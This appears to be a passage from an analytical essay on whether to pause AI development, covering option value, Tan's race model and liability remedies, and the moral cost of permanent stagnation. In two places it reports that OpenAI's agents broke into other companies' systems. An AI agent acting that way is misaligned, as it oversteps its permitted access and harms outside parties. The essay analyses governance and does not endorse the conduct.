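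Countries might also vote on a halt for reasons unrelated to safety. According to the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, American state legislatures have used the threat of letting an agency expire to limit the executive branch's influence over it. A country with a vote on an international halt could likewise demand trade concessions for agreeing to lift it, or refuse because its own industry had fallen behind.

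### Preparing to pause

Governments can build the means to halt a technology without halting it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* separates building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping AI development on demand, from deciding to use it. The machinery is itself an option, which governments pay for now and may never use.

The two-period example, in which launching now was worth 80, illustrates what this option might be worth. Suppose tests during development reveal whether the technology is dangerous without delaying its launch. In the 80% of cases where it is safe, people launch it at once and get 100. In the other 20%, they pause while researchers try to fix it, which is worth 54.5 if the researchers succeed half the time. The total is 90.9, so the ability to pause is worth 10.9.

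Building the machinery and pausing only after a bad test also reduces the harm from entrenchment. If every pause had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the value of this approach would fall from 90.9 to 90, because most of the time there would be no pause. The value of pausing immediately to test and fix the technology would fall from 90.1 to 82.1.

The advantage depends on getting a warning before the catastrophe, and on building a system for imposing a halt before the warning comes. That system may also be dangerous. An agency that can shut down data centres can use that power against a government's opponents, and officials who have built the system may be too ready to use it.

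In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. It warned that society may need "the option to buy time" but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

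The request does not specify how much to slow down or when. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed US regulations in response, and defined pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level are developed in a country or worldwide.

### Why one competitor cannot wait

A single competitor may not have the option to wait. If it pauses and a rival launches, it faces the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else, and it loses the prize if the launch succeeds. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI companies as being in this position. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

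Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this into a mathematical model. Two countries or companies compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task that a human can. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, and I the cost of launching. The leader, who launches first, gives up a share S of the prize to the follower. A disaster costs each of them D. Then:

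leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

But the leader expects to gain from the launch only if:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The second threshold can be much higher. Tan calls the gap between them the "suicide region", where each player would rather launch than let the other do so, even though it expects to lose by launching.

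For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, launching costs 10, the winner keeps everything, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each player 500. The leader expects to lose 30, but the follower expects to lose 100. Each therefore prefers to lead, although both would be better off if neither launched. A player would rather lead than follow whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but would expect a gain only if it were worth more than 137.5. If a disaster cost 1,000 instead, the prize would have to be worth more than 262.5 for the leader to expect a gain, but players would still prefer to lead whenever it was worth more than 12.5, so the worse disaster would not make them more careful.

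The result is worse when players distrust each other's precautions. In the example, a player that thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70% believes that launching first would reduce the expected loss by 50. It would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worth nothing. The players most worried about disaster may therefore race hardest.

Tan's conclusion depends on assuming that if one player holds back, the other will launch anyway. If holding back made the rival more likely to wait, the loss from disaster would no longer cancel out. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint can be stable when the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, but he replies that they model the choice before a race begins, while he models one already under way. Real competitors may be somewhere in between, since AI companies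 have sometimes paused while their rivals carried on. Tan's equations also compare payoffs only at the moment of launch, so they do not show how long anyone should wait. He leaves valuing the option to wait to future research.

### Making it worth waiting

In Tan's model, waiting becomes worthwhile again if the rules change what players gain or lose by going first. One such rule makes the developer who launches pay for a disaster. Tan finds that this closes the suicide region when the liability reaches 2D, the combined loss of both players. An earlier draft, *The Suicide Region* (2025), suggests collecting the money through catastrophe bonds, escrowed funds or strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless.

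Nobody could collect damages after extinction. Tan answers that the threat of liability may still deter a developer, who cannot know in advance whether a failure would kill everyone or only cause a smaller disaster for which the developer would have to pay. But the damages would probably exceed any company's assets, and no court could easily enforce them against a powerful state.

Another way is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to distribute its gains. In the numerical example, the follower would need about 48% of the prize to close the suicide region. The promise may be hard to enforce, because Tan assumes that AGI would give the winner overwhelming power, and a country with that power could refuse to share.

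Monitoring could keep a pause stable early on by showing each player that its rival is still far from a launch. But when one player gets close, monitoring also reveals that to the other, which may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Monitoring may therefore fail when a launch is near, which is when Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good. Tan argues that sharing the prize would reduce this danger.

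He doubts that a smaller disaster would stop the race, because it would mainly convince players that D was large, and D cancels out. Such a disaster would help if it led governments to impose liability or require the winner to share. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents fit this account fairly well so far. They prompted OpenAI to stop some of its training for a time, while Altman and many AI employees called for industry-wide changes that no company could make alone.

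Sharing the prize can also make a pause too hard to end. If each player gets half, the leader always does worse than the follower by the cost of launching, even when the technology is perfectly safe. Each would then prefer the other to go first, and both might keep waiting. Giving the follower a smaller share would restore the incentive to lead once the technology was safe, but also part of the incentive to race.

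## How bad lasting stagnation would be

Two rivals who each wait for the other to launch could leave a safe technology unused for good. How much that would matter depends on what the halted world is worth. Someone following maxipok puts its worth at zero, the same as extinction. The two-period example used made-up values, and raising the halted world's worth from 10 to 50 out of 100 made a much larger risk of a permanent halt acceptable. Bostrom's argument for a figure very close to zero rests on the size of the future that a halted world would miss.

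### The size of the loss

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom says that stagnation is "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because both would ruin the prospects of almost every later generation. Mature technology would let people get far more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and space settlement would give them far more matter and energy. A civilisation that stagnated before reaching technological maturity would miss both gains.

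A stagnant civilisation could still have a long history on Earth. Bostrom estimates 10¹⁶ future lives there, or about 10¹⁸ years of life. But a civilisation that settled other star systems could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, even if only one star in a thousand had a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. If future minds ran mainly on computers powered by starlight, the lower bound would be 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

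A billion years on Earth would amount to one part in 10¹⁶ of the biological figure. Doubling the population or making everyone much happier would hardly change that. Doubts about space travel make little difference either, because even if humanity had only one chance in a trillion of reaching the biological figure, the expected loss from giving up that chance would be 10,000 times as large as the whole billion years on Earth. So for anyone who adds up lives in this way, extinction tomorrow and a peaceful billion years on Earth are almost equally bad compared with what might have been.

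Arguments like this are contentious, and Bostrom acknowledges that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with extremely small chances and infinite values. Someone can reasonably refuse to base the decision on a one-in-a-trillion chance alone.

The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion about extinction from much smaller numbers. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. A stagnant civilisation would still have that long future, so Parfit's argument is a reason to fear extinction much more than stagnation. The two become comparable only if the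 loss from stagnation includes the chance to settle other stars.

### Other moral views

To compare views, let s be the value of a permanently halted world as a share of the value of a successful launch, with extinction at zero. People can find their own s by asking what is the highest risk of extinction they would accept rather than give up a technology for good. A launch with risk p is worth 1 − p, and never launching is worth s, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − s. Someone who would accept at most a 30% risk has an s of 70%.

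The figures above are based on total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing and puts s at practically zero. Some people who care about future generations think that extra lives add less and less value, so that the total value approaches a limit. MacAskill and Assadi considered such a limit in their criticism of maxipok. If the limit were low enough for Earth's population alone to come close to it, s would be near 100%, and stagnation would hardly be a catastrophe.

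On a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, Bostrom's figures of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch give an s of about 3%. A permanent halt then looks nearly as bad as extinction, even though it kills nobody. The low figure depends on how much people value years of life centuries ahead. The table shows s under several assumptions, using his inputs.

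| What people care about | s | Highest risk worth taking rather than never launching |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 3% | 97% |
| Years of life, with extra years worth less to those who have many | 7% | 93% |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | 56% | 44% |
| The same, if life after a launch is twice as good | 28% | 72% |
| Years of life, if a launch adds only 20 years | 67% | 33% |

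A 3% discount rate has such a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are so far in the future that it gives them almost no weight. The "full cup" view, which Bostrom rejects, would also raise s, since most people would reach 70 anyway.

All these calculations treat a missing year as the same loss whatever caused it. Many people think it is much worse to kill someone than to fail to give them a longer life, so their s would be higher than the table suggests. But in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept an even larger one.

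**A good life on Earth.** The philosopher Robert Adams based his concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project. As Bostrom quotes him, the project includes a more just and peaceful society, science, philosophy, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and the lives of people's children and grandchildren. Bostrom infers that Adams would have a strong reason to avoid any existential catastrophe, since it would end the project or drastically curtail it. Extinction would end it. A permanent halt would prevent some research, limiting a quest for knowledge that Adams described as potentially endless, but people could still raise children, compose music and make their laws fairer. Adams also cared more about the shape of human history than about the quantity of wellbeing in it. His reasons seem to support an s well above zero, though they don't give a specific value.

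According to Bostrom, James Lenman argued that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon. If so, a civilisation that stagnated but lasted many thousands of years might miss very little. But a distant extinction would also be unimportant, so Lenman's view supports pausing only if the threatened extinction is near.

Some people would count part of technological maturity as a loss. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that biotechnology might change human nature and so undermine the basis of human rights. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks that permanently ruling out radical changes to human biology might be an existential catastrophe. They could therefore agree about what a halt would lead to and still disagree about whether it would be bad.

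**Less suffering.** If preventing suffering takes priority, a larger civilisation may be worse. Brian Tomasik argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that space settlement would probably increase total suffering, even if human values guided it. If he is right, a halted world could be better than a successful launch, and the scale from 0 to 100% no longer works. The timing model also fails, because it assumes success is the best outcome. Bostrom notes that on some theories certain states are much worse than nonexistence, but he does not explore the consequences.

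Stagnation would not be an easy choice for someone with this view either. Wild animals would go on suffering for as long as Earth stayed habitable, and people without advanced technology could do little about it. Bostrom thinks that if helping them is important, even a mature civilisation that left them to suffer could count as flawed. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue space settlement, rather than try to block it, in exchange for stronger safeguards against the worst outcomes.

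Bostrom argues that many moral outlooks agree on preventing existential catastrophe, and he mentions duties to ancestors and descendants, respect for what people want, and religious objections to destroying God's creation. Most of these count much more strongly against extinction than against stagnation. A stagnant generation can still pass on what it inherited to its children, and it does not destroy God's creation. So fewer moral outlooks support the claim that stagnation is about as bad as extinction than support the claim that extinction is terrible.

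Someone who is unsure which view is right could average the shares. A person equally confident in total utilitarianism and in a view that sets s at 90% would get about 45%. This assumes that a successful launch is equally valuable on both views. If people instead compared the absolute number of lives at stake, even a little confidence in total utilitarianism would push s almost to zero. Bostrom calls the right treatment of moral uncertainty an open question. In a reply to readers of the 2026 paper, he mentioned a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to how plausible it is. Delegates for total utilitarianism would then have to bargain with the others, however many lives are at stake on their view.

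### What the share does to the best delay

The basic timing model counted a permanent pause as a total loss. Suppose instead that it keeps a share s of full value. When the remaining transition risk is p, launching is worth 1 − p. If the pause becomes permanent, people lose 1 − p but keep s. Waiting slightly longer is worthwhile as long as:

r × p > m × (1 − p) + λ × (1 − p − s)

The left-hand side is the safety gained from research. The right-hand side adds the expected loss from a background catastrophe to the expected loss from permanence. The two sides are equal, and people should launch, when:

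p = (m + λ(1 − s)) / (m + λ + r)

When s is zero, this is the rule for someone following maxipok. The next table uses the same inputs as the earlier example, with an initial risk of 20%, research that cuts it by 10% a year, and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Share of value a stagnant world keeps (s) | Best delay if entrenchment risk is 2% a year | Transition risk at launch | Highest entrenchment risk at which any pause is worthwhile |
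|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 2 years | 16.6% | 2.5% a year |
| 25% | 4 years | 12.7% | 3.7% a year |
| 50% | 8 years | 8.7% | 6.8% a year |
| 75% | 14 years | 4.7% | about 40% a year |
| 90% | 20 years | 2.4% | Any |

At an entrenchment risk of 2% a year, raising s from zero to 50% lengthens the best delay from under two years to about eight. The pause's gain over an immediate launch also rises, from less than half a percentage point of full value to almost five points.

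If s is at least 80%, no entrenchment risk is high enough to rule out a pause. Launching immediately is worth 80% of full value, so even a halt that became permanent on its first day would be no worse than launching.

Treating a pause like an ordinary law gave entrenchment risks of about 4%, 5% or 15% a year, depending on what counted as permanent. Under maxipok, a pause was not worthwhile at any of these rates in this example. If s is 50%, a pause is worthwhile at 4% and 5%, and if s is about two-thirds, it is worthwhile even at 15%. Two people could therefore agree on the evidence about laws and on the danger of the technology, but disagree about whether to pause because one of them would be fairly content with a world that never developed it.

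### Whether a halt could last for ever

The share s also depends on how long a halt lasts, because a halted world that later resumes and launches safely loses very little on the impersonal view. As Bostrom noted, a plateau is less likely to persist over a longer period, and at the average rate of repeal an ordinary law would almost certainly be gone within ten thousand years. A halt would have an even chance of lasting a billion years only if its yearly chance of ending were less than one in a billion.

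Halts that last only through inertia or habit will almost certainly end on that timescale, unless a catastrophe comes first. MacAskill makes a similar point about economic and technological stagnation in *What We Owe the Future*. The world contains many societies, and growth can resume if just one of them recovers a culture that favours innovation. He still takes long stagnation seriously, partly because a shrinking population and a more uniform world culture would leave fewer places for a recovery to begin. A worldwide ban would cause a similar problem by applying the same rule everywhere.

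A regime that actively blocked change, like the surveillance state Bostrom imagined, might last much longer. He describes a long trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations, and says that extrapolating this trend might suggest an eventual "singleton", a single decision-maker for the whole world. Better surveillance would also help each state monitor its own population. None of this shows that such a regime could go millions of years without corruption, quarrels over succession or a change of heart among its officials.

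The best argument that stagnation could last extremely long assumes advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he later called this one of the weakest parts of his case. He described his treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and said no detailed technical report supported it. He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

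Riedel later developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Institutions have usually changed because their members die, disagree or misread what the founders wanted. The three argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these causes, largely because goals could be copied and checked exactly, as MacAskill and Assadi also describe. If the institution also had no serious rivals, they think it could keep pursuing its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this would be feasible, not that anyone will do it.

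This argument is weaker against a halt on superintelligence than against a ban on some other technology, such as human genetic enhancement, because an institution could use advanced AI to enforce the other ban indefinitely. A regime that obeyed its own ban on superintelligence would lack the systems that could make it last. If it secretly kept them, it could probably develop everything else it wanted, and by Bostrom's definition a civilisation that can do that easily is already mature. That would be a flawed realization instead of stagnation. It could be just as bad, but the danger would come from who holds the technology.

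The kind of halt that is most likely to last may also be the worst to live under. A ban that survives because nobody bothers to repeal it could leave people free and fairly prosperous, so s might be high, but one determined government might end it. A regime that monitors everyone could last longer, but fewer people would think the resulting world worth much. An estimate that takes the duration from one kind of halt and s from the other describes a world that is unlikely to exist.

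The chance of recovery should be counted only once, because counting it in both λ and s would make pausing look safer than it is. If λ is the risk that a pause outlasts its purpose, s should include the possibility that people later resume. If λ already excludes pauses that would end before a catastrophe, as it does in the estimate of just under 4% a year, s should cover only the value of life during the halt.

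### A halted world is still in danger

Giving up one technology leaves every other danger in place, and how serious those dangers are depends on where progress stops. Humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom thinks they are unlikely to kill everyone in the next hundred years. He thinks most of the risk comes from human activity. If progress stopped at today's level, humanity would still have nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, but not the defences that later technology might supply. MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who would only get tired by staying still and would be safe at the top.

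The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, works out how much a future is worth if its dangers persist. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is:

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand, and at the Stern Review's rate of about 9.5%, between nine and ten. A halted world that stayed that dangerous would therefore fall far short of Bostrom's billion years on Earth.

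This seems to help the critic of pausing, since a short future is worth little. But s compares the halted future with the future after a successful launch, which may also be dangerous. Suppose that a halted world faces a 20% risk each century and is worth four centuries. The table compares it with several futures after a launch, using Thorstad's formulas.

| What follows a successful launch | Value in present centuries | s |
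|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 20%, and centuries get no better | 4 | 100% |
| Risk stays at 20%, and the value of a century grows steadily (twice as good in the second, three times in the third) | 20 | 20% |
| Risk stays at 20%, and value grows with the square of time | 180 | 2% |
| Risk falls at once to 1%, with no growth in value | 99 | 4% |
| Risk falls at once to 0.1%, with no growth in value | 999 | 0.4% |

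The argument that stagnation is a disaster because it leaves humanity in danger works only if new technology would soon make the world much safer, or if life would improve so quickly that even a short technologically mature future would be worth far more than a stagnant one. Otherwise, humanity would lose little by stagnating.

Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a "time of perils" that will soon give way to lasting safety. If technology is dangerous now because it gives people new means of destruction, future technology might be more dangerous still. Writers who expect humanity to become wise enough to cope, such as Ord, have not explained how or why this would happen so soon. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's growth model one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but objects that it makes risk depend on how much people consume. Most of those who expect high risk attribute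 it to advances in fields such as AI and biotechnology, and more spending on safety may not offset the danger from these advances. Safety research can even add danger, because a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it.

Bostrom and others have suggested that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single actor capable of managing every other risk. This is the most important case for a pause on superintelligence, but Thorstad leaves it out, saying it raises questions about AI that he could not address in one paper. Someone who finds the suggestion convincing can accept all his other objections and still regard a permanent ban on superintelligence as an enormous loss.

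If Thorstad is right that the danger will persist, extinction would also be a smaller loss. In the simple model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century of human existence, whatever the original risk was. A pause that halved this century's risk but left later centuries' risk unchanged would be worth half a century of human existence. That is still a great deal, but far less than the astronomical numbers that led Bostrom to treat a delay of millions of years as brief. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for the weekend should spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, because a long life probably follows. The person at risk for the year is very unlikely to survive it whatever happens, and does better to make the time pleasant.

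The risk in a halted world could fall below 20% a century, however. People could still dismantle weapons, improve vaccines and build better shelters, which mostly don't depend on reaching maturity. If they brought the risk down to 1% a century, their future would be worth 99 centuries instead of four, and s would rise from 0.4% to about 10%, even compared with a successful launch that cut the risk to 0.1%. Lowering the risk would also give a stagnant world more time in which someone might decide to resume.
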